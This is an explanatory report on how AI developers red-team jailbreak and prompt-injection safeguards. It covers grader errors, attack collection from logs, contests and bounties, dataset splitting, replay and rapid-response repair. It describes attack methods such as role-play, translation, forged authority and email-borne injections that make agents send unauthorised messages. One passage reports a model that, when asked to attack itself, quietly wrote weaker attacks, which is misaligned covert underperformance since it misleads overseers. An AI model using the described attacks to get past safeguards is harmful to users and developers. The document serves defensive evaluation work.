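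The choice of what to look for had a larger effect than the remaining differences between the five texts. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical difference in the kind of harm named changes the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference in target model. An exercise may find few problems of some kind because its instructions barely mentioned them. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions with the results, or at least describe them where the full text might help an attacker.

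### One successful idea, many times

An attack program that earns a reward for each success gains little by searching for a second method once one works. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a collection of attacks. They gave an attacking model 14 written policies instead of a list of harmful requests. Each policy described a category of unsafe content, such as violent crime or privacy violations, and the model wrote 20,000 prompts for each. They ran every prompt five times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and counted it as successful only if an automated judge found all five answers unsafe.

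They then measured three properties besides the success rate:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeeded.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, which a program estimates by grouping prompts with similar meanings.
- Fidelity is resemblance to what real users type. A small language model trained on real users' prompts measures how surprising each text is, and the score divides the figure for real prompts by the figure for the attacks. An attack collection as predictable as real prompts would score 1.

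| Attacking model | Policies covered, of 14 | Attack success rate | Distinct topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on its own successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained, with similar examples removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
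| Trained, with a preference for users' wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker on its own successes more than doubled the success rate, but the successful prompts covered fewer topics and looked less like real users' prompts. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by only 3.7 percentage points. With both changes, the attacker did better than the untrained one on every measure, so a team can improve all of them up to a point before it has to choose between them. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage when discovering risks, diversity when collecting training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will misbehave with real users.

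These measures also have blind spots. Diversity counts topics, so an attacker that used a single trick on 300 topics would score very well, even though a defender could learn less from those attacks than from ten different tricks on one topic. Fidelity compares the attacks with ordinary users' prompts, but people trying to get past a safeguard may write quite differently.

An attacking model may also refuse to attack. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, compared attacks written by a separate session of a model with attacks written by the session under attack. When the target session had to write the next attack against itself, refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, and the share of tasks with a successful attack fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. In one setup the model rarely refused, but the success rate still fell sharply, apparently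 because the model wrote weaker attacks instead of openly refusing. A team that looks only at the success rate could easily mistake refusals or weak attacks for a strong safeguard.

Ordinary software errors can have the same effect. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack program against one model with several reasonable variations in formatting, filtering and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In another test, mishandling a single invisible space character reduced the success rate by 28%.

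### What the grader lets through and what it invents

A person, or more often a program, has to decide whether each attack worked. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the grader counted them as successes because it only checked for that phrase.

The paper shows that even a moderately good grader produces mostly false reports when successes are rare. Suppose that 5% of attacks really succeed, and that the grader flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The paper treats these as roughly realistic rates for simple phrase-matching graders. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed and the grader flags 45 of them. It also flags 285 of the 950 failures. The share of its reports that are correct is

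0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14,

so about six of every seven reported jailbreaks are spurious. The problem becomes worse as the safeguard improves. If only 0.5% of attacks succeed and the grader stays the same, fewer than 2% of its reports are correct. Engineers can then spend most of their repair time on weaknesses that don't exist.

The five successes that the grader missed are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to recheck them. They may also have something in common. If a team grades its attacks with a classifier similar to the one in its safeguard, the grader is more likely to misjudge the same answers as the safeguard, and the team then records those successful attacks as failures.

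Attack programs also learn to exploit graders. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker was supposed to make the model print a particular phrase, but it earned a high score by repeating a string many times. This showed a tendency of language models but little about the defence. Automatic scoring also failed in some cases in their contest, and human judges decided the appeals.

### Why finding more bugs may not be enough

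A team with varied testers, careful instructions and a good grader may still fail to find the weakness that a particular attacker finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this with a calculation about ordinary software. In his example, a large product has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

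With a million such bugs, some bug turns up about once every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours, ten times what he gives Brian. Correcting the error strengthens his argument. He writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian would probably have found only about one of the ten.

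The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that both men search at random. In practice some bugs are much easier to find, and both men tend to find those first, so Brian's chances are better than 1%. How much better depends on how much the bugs vary in difficulty.

Anderson considers three possibilities that could help the defender. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy could make up for that with 100 helpers, or a market where attackers trade what they find. The second is that a single fix may remove many bugs together. The third is that the part of the system that matters for security may be small enough to search thoroughly. The single fix seems the most promising for language models. For example, some agents settle their plan before reading outside material. Searching a small critical part is harder to imagine when any text a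 user types can affect the whole model.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A team can use two separate searches to estimate roughly how many weaknesses a safeguard has. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team finds 40 distinct weaknesses, outsiders find 25, and 10 are on both lists. The team has found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the team has found about 40% of the total, which must then be

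40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different weaknesses, so about 45 remain unseen.

Both groups must search the same version of the safeguard. If the team fixes the weaknesses it finds before the outsiders start, the outsiders can't find them too, and the small overlap makes the estimate too high. Every recorded weakness must also be real. If 10 of the team's 40 were grader errors that the outsiders didn't repeat, the estimate should be 30 × 25 / 10 = 75. It is also difficult to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness, because each can be reworded endlessly. If the judges match attacks too readily, they overstate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

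The method also assumes that the second group is no more likely to find a weakness the first group found than any other weakness. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because testers inside and outside a company read the same papers, follow the same forums and use similar attack programs. Suppose there are really 200 weaknesses, and the two groups find 40 and 25 of them. If the searches were independent, they would share about 40 × 25 / 200 = 5. If similar habits raise the overlap to 10, the formula gives a total of 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The groups have found 55 different weaknesses between them, so the team believes that 45 remain when the true number is 145. The estimate is also too low when some weaknesses are easier to find than others, even if the groups have nothing in common, because both find the easy ones first. A weakness that neither group would ever think of appears on neither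 list, so it doesn't affect the estimate.

When the groups are alike, the estimate is therefore better read as a minimum. It is also imprecise, because with 100 weaknesses and two independent searches, chance could easily produce an overlap of 8 or 12 instead of 10, which would change the estimate to 125 or 83. Finally, it counts trivial and dangerous weaknesses equally.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

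Anderson's calculation includes Brian's testing hours but leaves out the advantage of having the source code. A team that knows how its safeguard works can start with the parts it trusts least instead of searching at random. Knowing how MELON worked made the automated attack against it more successful, and Nasr and colleagues write that whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. The contest entrants, by contrast, did not know which defences they might be facing. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system, which would combine insiders' knowledge with a greater variety of people.

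Insiders can also see why an attack failed. An outsider usually sees only a refusal or an ordinary answer, which could mean that the model recognised the attack, never read it, or started to obey and then stopped. Kang and colleagues tested how much a fuller view helps the attacker on simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded in 63.2% of tasks when the session under attack diagnosed each failure from its own full record and a separate session wrote the next attack, compared with 57.3% when a separate critic diagnosed the failures from the information passed to it. Removing the model's reasoning from the record lowered the success rate of direct misuse from 42% to 25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

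The team can also attack a safeguard before release, when there are no real attacks on it to collect. In the invented example, the team could have closed the ten shared weaknesses before an outsider used them, but it would still have learned of the other 15 only from the outsiders. The similar habits that spoil the estimate help here, since a team that thinks like its attackers will find more of the weaknesses they will use.

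## What do collected real attacks show, and how should they be replayed?

A team that wants attacks it would not have thought of has to get them from outsiders. It can search its production logs, read abuse reports, copy prompts from public forums, or pay people through contests and bounties. None of these sources gives a representative sample of what attackers try.

| Source | Who attacks | Why | What the sample leaves out |
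|---|---|---|---|
| Production logs | Anyone who uses the product | Curiosity, forbidden content, fraud or worse | Attacks nobody noticed; attackers who chose another model |
| Abuse reports | People whose victims or witnesses complained | Usually theft, harassment or other gain | Jailbreaks that satisfied the user; injections the victim never noticed |
| Public jailbreak collections | Hobbyists who share prompts | Reputation, fun, uncensored chat | Attacks that people keep secret or sell |
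| Contests | Volunteers and professional testers | Prizes, rankings, practice | Goals the organisers did not set |
| Bounties | Security researchers, vetted specialists | Money and credit | Whatever the rules exclude |

### Logs and forums

A product's own logs most closely match what its safeguard faces, but outsiders rarely see them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that privacy restrictions prevent researchers from seeing providers' traffic, so they use public sets of conversations instead.

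The number of attacks found in such a set depends heavily on the rule for recognising one. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined 2.2 million conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They counted a jailbreak attempt whenever an automatic score rated the user's text as toxic, and a success when the answer was toxic too. About 5% of the conversations qualified as attempts. Piet and colleagues took some 19,700 prompts from WildChat, one of the same sources, had a small model answer them, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation program had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, about 0.3% of the total. Neither figure is the true rate. The toxicity rule counts swearing at a chatbot as an attempt, and as a success if the chatbot swears back, but it misses a polite request for help with a poison. The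 second method misses any jailbreak that failed on the small model.

This matters for the main finding of Creo and colleagues, that jailbreak attempts hardly differed from ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and did not become more complex over time. They conclude that ordinary users have reached a ceiling and that talk of an endless arms race is exaggerated. That may be right about casual users, but skilled attackers have good reason to avoid toxic wording, so the most sophisticated attempts could well have ended up among the "normal" conversations. Creo and colleagues also say their data can't rule out that researchers develop better attacks, which ordinary users then copy.

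Public forums contain attacks that people chose to share. The best-known study of them, *Do Anything Now* (2023), tested models that are now obsolete, but it shows how these collections come about. Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, between December 2022 and December 2023. They classified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had tagged them as such. These came from 803 accounts, of which 79% shared only one jailbreak, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

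Piet and colleagues relabelled this collection so they could train detectors on it. Of 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks, they kept 938 as universal jailbreaks. Most of the others were long role-plays written to get explicit stories, which nobody could reuse for a different request. In the original study, three people had checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, so the difference probably comes less from careless labelling than from the two groups needing different definitions of "jailbreak".

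### Contests record every attempt

Unlike a company reading its logs, contest organisers can assume that nearly every input is an attempted attack, and they see the attacks that the defences missed. They can also choose an attack goal that a program can check.

In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Entering the right password confirms that the attack worked. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in just over five weeks of late 2024. They then resubmitted the last prompt of each session to three defences: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the conversation, and stricter instructions. Only 14.5% of these prompts were blocked by every one of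 the three, so the defences stop different attacks. Of the players who reached a final level combining all three, 3% to 6% beat it, depending on the application. Pfister and colleagues warn that stealing a password is a narrow task and that other products need their own tests.

LLMail-Inject did something similar for prompt injection. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and won if it sent a message its user had not asked for and no defence detected the attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 submissions from 839 people in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. The organisers explained how the defences worked and strengthened them between the rounds.

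Fewer than 1% of first-round submissions succeeded, but the success rate is much higher when counted by team. In the scenario where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind a text classifier eventually succeeded. With a language model as the detector, the share was 32%, and with all the defences together it was 17%. Across all scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier and 506 before first beating the language model. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to report the share of teams that succeed, because a rate per submission depends on how long people kept trying and where they chose to spend their effort.

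### Bounty rules choose the attacks

The reports a bounty programme collects depend on which attacks it pays for. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 that covers, among other things, prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least 50% of the time. It excludes general jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy. The programme also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes.

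These rules make sense for a company that doesn't want to pay repeatedly for an attack copied from the same forum post. But they exclude widely known attacks, which makes the reports a poor guide to everyday attacks. They also exclude unreliable ones. An injection that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, although an attacker who got it in front of 10,000 agents would hijack about 1,000 of them.

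OpenAI handles some jailbreaks in private campaigns. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only biological and chemical risk in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got all ten of the bounty's questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. Only vetted applicants could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found.

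The prizes encourage people to look for one very general attack in one dangerous field. People who find a narrower method, or who come second, have less reason to report what they found. If the secrecy agreement works, successful attacks from this campaign won't appear on any forum, so public collections will lack some of the attacks that matter most.

Contests change with their sponsors' needs too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that opened in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI are sponsoring $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan is adding scenarios each week until 2 November. The contest covers only prompt injection. Its rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent, which probably excludes fully automated attacks. All models on the public platform have their safeguards in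 place, but vetted testers under non-disclosure agreements sometimes privately attack models without them.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If contests lose people like this lawyer, the attacks they collect may come to resemble those of the companies' own engineers.

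### Unseen, harmless and outdated attacks

A log of detected attacks leaves out the attacks the detector missed. LLMail-Inject gives some idea of how many that can be, because the organisers kept every submission. In the first round, about 41,000 submissions made the assistant call its email tool, though not always with the right address and text. The defences missed about 7,200 of them, more than one in six. A company that logged only flagged inputs would have recorded only the other 34,000. Replaying those against the same detectors would give an attack success rate near zero, no matter how many attacks like the missed ones were getting through.

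The missed attacks also differ from the detected ones. The assistant called the tool in about 19% of the detected submissions and only 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which an email that pushes the model hard enough to work is also easier to detect. A team can reduce the bias toward detected attacks by reading a random sample of unflagged traffic or running a second detector that works differently.

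Frequency is a poor guide to harm. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 logged attempts seek explicit stories and the other ten seek help with a weapon. If a fix stops all the story attempts but none of the weapon attempts, the attack success rate is at most 0.1%, even though the ten most worrying attempts may all have succeeded. The team should sort attacks by the harm they could do before ranking them by frequency.

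Attacks also lose effectiveness at very different speeds. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, success rates fell below 10% for about 71% of the shared prompts that Shen and colleagues tested. The emails from LLMail-Inject remained more effective. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on models that had not been in the contest, the emails triggered the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. On the agent benchmarks the team cites for comparison, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so these old attacks by people revealed a weakness that newer template tests had missed.

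MetaSecAlign followed the instructions in 32% of the replayed emails, which is between the rates for static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The tasks differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but varied human attacks would plausibly be harder to resist than a single template and easier than an attack fitted to the model.

If old attacks rarely succeed, the developer may have fixed the weakness or blocked only the exact wording, or the new model may be vulnerable to different attacks. Jain and colleagues measured poor transfer between models, which fits the last explanation. A team has to change the attacks to tell these explanations apart.

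### Confirm the attack, then group the variants

The team should first check that the attack works at all by rerunning it on the version it supposedly beat, with the same tools, documents and settings, and having a person read the answers. One run isn't enough. Five runs in a row would fail only 3% of the time for an attack that works half the time, the minimum in OpenAI's public programme, but 59% of the time for one that works one time in ten. The team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the weaker attack succeed. If the old version no longer exists, the team can run the attack on the current model with the safeguard switched off, which at least shows whether there is anything for the safeguard to stop.

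Next the team groups the variants by technique, so that a thousand rewordings of one trick aren't counted as a thousand weaknesses. Many attacks belong in more than one group because attackers combine techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which analyses jailbreak attempts from a contest, most conversations carry more than one technique label. Sorting by similar wording can also leave many prompts ungrouped. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried it, one program found 198 groups but left out 92,615 prompts. They also had a language model read the successful second-round attacks in batches of ten and revise a list of techniques as it went, which produced 12 families. A team can do something similar and record every technique that an attack uses.

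### Why a random split leaks

The team then divides the attacks into repair data and held-out test data. The obvious method is to divide them at random, and with collected attacks it can fail badly. Here is an invented collection of 20 attacks:

| Attacker | Technique | Month | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Role-play | January | 8 |
| Ben | Role-play, reworked from a prompt Ana posted | February | 4 |
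| Ana | Translation | March | 4 |
| Chen | Forged authority | April | 4 |

Attacks that share a technique here are near-copies of each other. Suppose also that the retrained classifier has learned nothing general, so it blocks every attack that closely resembles one in its repair data and no others.

With a random split of 15 attacks for repair and five for testing, a test attack gets through only if all its near-copies are in the test set with it. This can't happen to a role-play attack, because there are 12 of them and only five places. For one of the translation attacks, the other three must take three of the four remaining places, and the chance of that is

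(4/19) × (3/18) × (2/17) ≈ 0.4%.

The chance is the same for Chen's attacks. The measured attack success rate will therefore almost always be zero, even for a classifier that can't stop any new technique.

| How the team splits the attacks | Test attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | Almost always 0% |
| By attacker, holding out Ben | 4 | 0% |
| By attacker, holding out Chen | 4 | 100% |
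| By date, repairing with January's attacks only | 12 | 67% |
| By technique, holding out role-play | 12 | 100% |

Splitting by attacker alone fails when people copy each other, as Ben copied Ana, and splitting by date alone fails when old attacks stay in use. A team should make the test set differ from the repair data in attacker, date and technique where it can. In this collection, it could repair with everything up to March and test on Chen's attacks. If attacks combine techniques, the team can choose one technique and hold out every attack that uses it.

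The leak is easy to find in real collections. More than half of the LLMail-Inject submissions repeat the exact text of another submission, and many of the rest are presumably small revisions by the same team. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting by team and by round. The round matters because, in their results, Microsoft's text classifier detected 60% of the first-round attacks that triggered the tool but only 43% of those from the second. Later attacks were not harder for every defence, since the detectors that read a model's internal activity did better in the second round than in the first.

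Piet and colleagues' collection of about 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023 is an even clearer case. In it, 3,000 come from only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each paired with many harmful requests, so a random split would put nearly all of the 76 in both the training and test sets. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine, during which the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. These figures probably understate the miss rate on new jailbreaks, because popular old ones kept reappearing in the later months.

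The drawbacks of a strict split are that it removes whole techniques from the repair data and bases the result on few independent cases. In the invented collection, the team learns about one technique from the 12 role-play attacks, and it would learn hardly anything more from another 500 copies.

### Exact replays and changed ones

The team can now run the attacks against the current safeguard. The team starts with exact copies because people will reuse them, and because any difference from the earlier result must then come from a change in the system or from chance.

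The team then changes the attacks. After the November 2023 ChatGPT update, Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective shared prompts, which raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. A team that had replayed only the exact text would have greatly overestimated how well the update blocked these attacks.

A team can test how general a jailbreak is by changing the harmful request and keeping the rest of the text. Piet and colleagues automated this test. Their program separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, substitutes ten other requests for different kinds of harm, and checks the answers. If the model refuses them all, the text around the request was probably not what made the attack work. If the model keeps giving the same kind of harmful answer, it is ignoring the new requests and the attack serves only one purpose. If the answers contain at least five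 kinds of harm, the program classifies the text as a universal jailbreak. The result depends on the model that answers, so a team should repeat the test on its own product.

For a prompt injection, the equivalent is to change what the attacker wants the agent to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful emails to make GPT-4o upload a file or delete a calendar entry. The rewritten attacks worked in 28% and 45% of cases respectively, compared with 58% for the original goal. A repair that only stopped the assistant from sending unexpected emails would not stop these other attacks. Rewritten attacks can also serve as training data, but they must then stay on the repair side of the split along with their originals.

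If the safeguard stops exact replays of an attack but not altered versions, the team has probably blocked only the attack's specific text, leaving the technique usable. If it stops both, the fix covers at least the alterations tested.

### Harmless look-alikes

A repair can also stop an attack by blocking too much. The team can check for this by testing the repair on harmless requests that resemble each attack. If an attack used fiction to get information about a poison, the harmless version might be an ordinary crime story. For an injection hidden in a work email, it could be a real work email, which often contains instructions for somebody.

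Ordinary traffic is a poor test of whether a defence blocks harmless prompts, because little of it comes near the boundary between harmless prompts and attacks. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts and wrote another 60 that were legitimate but likely to set off the defences. For most of the defences they tested, the share of harmless prompts that got through differed greatly between the two sets. For example, a filter that blocks any prompt containing the word "password" would pass nearly all general conversation but block a question about how to choose a strong password.

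They also found that strict instructions made the models' answers shorter and changed their content even when nothing was blocked. The false refusal rate doesn't measure this side effect, so the team should read some of the answers to the look-alikes as well as count the refusals.

### Regression tests

Once a repair has passed, the team keeps the attack, its changed versions and its look-alikes as regression tests, and reruns them whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a classifier or a threshold. These tests check only whether an update has undone a repair, so the cases can come from the repair data, as long as nobody reports the result as the safeguard's success rate against new attacks.

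Safeguards can change when the model behind them changes. In WildChat's logs, Creo and colleagues found that the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 while users' messages stayed much the same, and they attribute the drop to a model update. They also attribute a slight rise in the final month to an update, although the rise was too small to matter in practice. Because outcomes vary from run to run, each test needs several runs and a rule for when to raise an alarm. An increase from no successes in 20 runs to five in 20 deserves investigation, while a single success may be chance.

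Replay can also estimate how common attacks fare, if the team weights each technique by how often people use it. Suppose 70% of attempts use a technique that succeeds 1% of the time, 25% use one that succeeds 4% of the time, and 5% use one that succeeds 40% of the time. The overall attack success rate is

0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.7%,

and more than half of the successes come from the rarest technique. The shares come from attacks that somebody noticed. If the rarest technique is also the hardest to detect, its real share is higher and so is the overall rate.

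### Renewing the test set

Repairing a safeguard against the attacks in a test set uses up that set, and collecting new attacks from people takes months. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose generating replacement test sets automatically. They ran published attack programs on four small open models, starting from 200 harmful requests. Of the resulting prompts, they kept the 500 that had worked on the most models and tested them on ten other models.

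The selected prompts had an average success rate of 82% on the new models, compared with 53% for 500 prompts drawn from the pool at random. Shared jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, combined with the same harmful requests, succeeded 27% of the time. To test whether the set could be replaced, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it without any of the original prompts. Of the 45 pairs of models, 41 ranked in the same order on both versions. A developer could therefore train on a test set, replace it, and still compare later models with earlier ones, at least roughly.

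Choosing only the strongest prompts makes it harder to tell models apart, because nearly every model fails the test. When the researchers spread the selection evenly over the 200 requests, the success rate fell to 73%, but the share of model pairs that the test could clearly separate rose from 71% to 84%. Neither success rate estimates how often real attackers would succeed, since programs wrote the attacks and the researchers selected them for strength. The method also doesn't measure false refusals, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't replace red-teaming.

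Replacing the prompts with newer ones doesn't make them adaptive either. Only 7% of the selected prompts worked on a version of Llama 3 retrained with Circuit Breakers, by far the lowest success rate among the models whose scores the study discusses individually. But when Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on every request.

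## How well does a defence repaired with known attacks withstand the next ones?

Retraining a safeguard on an attack usually stops that attack, but the repair is much more useful if it also stops whatever the attacker tries next. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) based their approach to defence in *Rapid Response* on this hope. Others had publicly broken supposedly robust safeguards, including Circuit Breakers, within hours of their publication, so they proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to work, watch for them, and repair quickly.

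### From one example to a thousand

In a rapid response, the team detects a successful attack and has a language model write many variants of it. The team then retrains a filter on these variants together with harmless requests, and checks on ordinary traffic that the filter hasn't started to block too much. The team uses variants because a filter trained on a single attack could memorise it.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six published jailbreak strategies. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens inputs. For each strategy, a larger Llama model made 1,000 attempts at writing a variant. It first summarised how the observed attack worked, then applied the same strategy to a different harmful request. Many of the results were poor copies, and some no longer asked for anything harmful. The researchers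 compared five ways of using this material:

| Repair method | How it uses the attacks and their variants |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on them |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match them, then blocks any input that fits a pattern |
| Embedding | Turns each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and trains a simple classifier on the numbers |
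| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt |
| Defence prompt | Adds a passage to the user's prompt that neutralised earlier attacks |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate (the share of test attacks that drew a harmful answer) by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants of the strategies. These are relative reductions, so a success rate of 50% would fall to 0.2% and 3.2% respectively. Regex also did well on the same strategies, but its results worsened much more on the unseen variants, as one would expect of a filter that looks for particular text.

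Guard fine-tuning worked much better with more generated variants. It left an average attack success rate of 12% without variants and about 1.3% with all 1,000 per strategy. For the run without variants, the researchers repeated the observed example until the training set was equally large, so the gain came from variety and not just from more training. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less reliably. The rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but between those two it sometimes rose as the models became more capable.

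The repair seemed to add few false refusals. Peng and colleagues set the retrained filter's threshold to refuse as often as the old one on the training data, and refusals of harmless WildChat prompts then rose only slightly. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers suspect the result is good partly because the filter was fitted to that source. They did not test harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, which a filter trained on thousands of attack variants seems most likely to refuse by mistake.

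### Variants chosen in advance

The 93.6% depends on what counted as an unseen variant, and the researchers specified the variants themselves. For a strategy that puts requests into code, for example, the variant used a different code. Nobody in the experiment studied a repaired filter to look for a way around it. Some of the attack programs revise their prompts as they run, but the researchers used them to produce the test sets and describe no further runs against the repaired filters.

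The figure therefore measures how well a repair carries over to changes the researchers had thought of. That is a harder test than replaying the same attacks, but it gives little evidence of how the repair would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the response works may design attacks to exploit it, and leave this to further research.

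The filter had also seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it handles a new one. A team could measure this by repairing the filter with examples of five strategies and testing it on the sixth.

A defence can also have a serious gap despite a good average. If the six unseen variants had all been equally successful before the repair, an average reduction of 93.6% could mean that five now fail completely and the sixth, which an attacker would use, keeps 6 × 6.4%, or about 38%, of its original success rate.

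### Attacks the team never notices

Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the user has received the answer. This is more plausible than recognising it before the answer is sent, because a later check can be slow or expensive and can involve a person. In their experiment, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. In a real product, an attack that the judge misses does not trigger a repair.

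Piet and colleagues updated a jailbreak detector without human judgement. After training on a month of labelled prompts, the detector labelled each week's new prompts itself and retrained on those labels. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the ten months from 4% to 0.3%, at a false refusal rate of 0.1%. Having people label all the prompts every week worked no better.

The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. If the detector recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, it adds the new version to its training data, which helps it recognise the next alteration. The method fails badly with a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and retraining then reinforces the mistake.

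Piet and colleagues therefore add the test that substitutes other harmful requests into a suspected jailbreak and looks at the model's answers. This test missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector (4.1%, at a false refusal rate of 1%), but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed. Because of its false refusal rate, it is better suited to alerting human analysts than to retraining a filter automatically. All these results assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

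### Repairs by people under attack

The online game Tensor Trust provides a rare record of what happened after people repaired real defences. Each player protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account and rewrite their instructions in response. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *What Victims Take Away* (2026) analysed the game's 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

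Most owners did not repair their defence after a breach, usually because they had stopped playing. They came back within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 breaches. When they came back, they changed the defence within a week in 78% of cases and within an hour in 32%. Among all breaches followed by a change within the week, the median delay was 2.9 hours.

Of the individual attacks closely resembling the one that had broken in, 52% succeeded before the victim changed the defence and 22% succeeded afterwards. The same kinds of attack kept succeeding about a quarter of the time against other players' accounts, so they hadn't stopped working in general. The success rate of the original attack, repeated word for word, fell from 86% to 36%, even though the victim had read it before rewriting the defence. Some victims may not have checked their new defence against it. When players both changed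 the defence and tried the attack on it, they made the change first about three quarters of the time, although the later trial could have been a test of the repair.

Chen and colleagues also measured how the benefit depends on an attack's resemblance to the original. To measure resemblance, they cut each text into overlapping strings of five characters and divided the number of strings the two texts share by the number that occur in either. The table shows how much more the success rate fell for the repaired account than for other accounts over the same period.

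| Attacks counted as the same | Fall in success rate, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 47.4 | 35.9 to 60.9 |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 24.5 | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 to 29.0 |

Each looser definition also includes the close copies, so the repairs probably helped even less against the more distant variants alone. The table doesn't include attacks written in completely new words.

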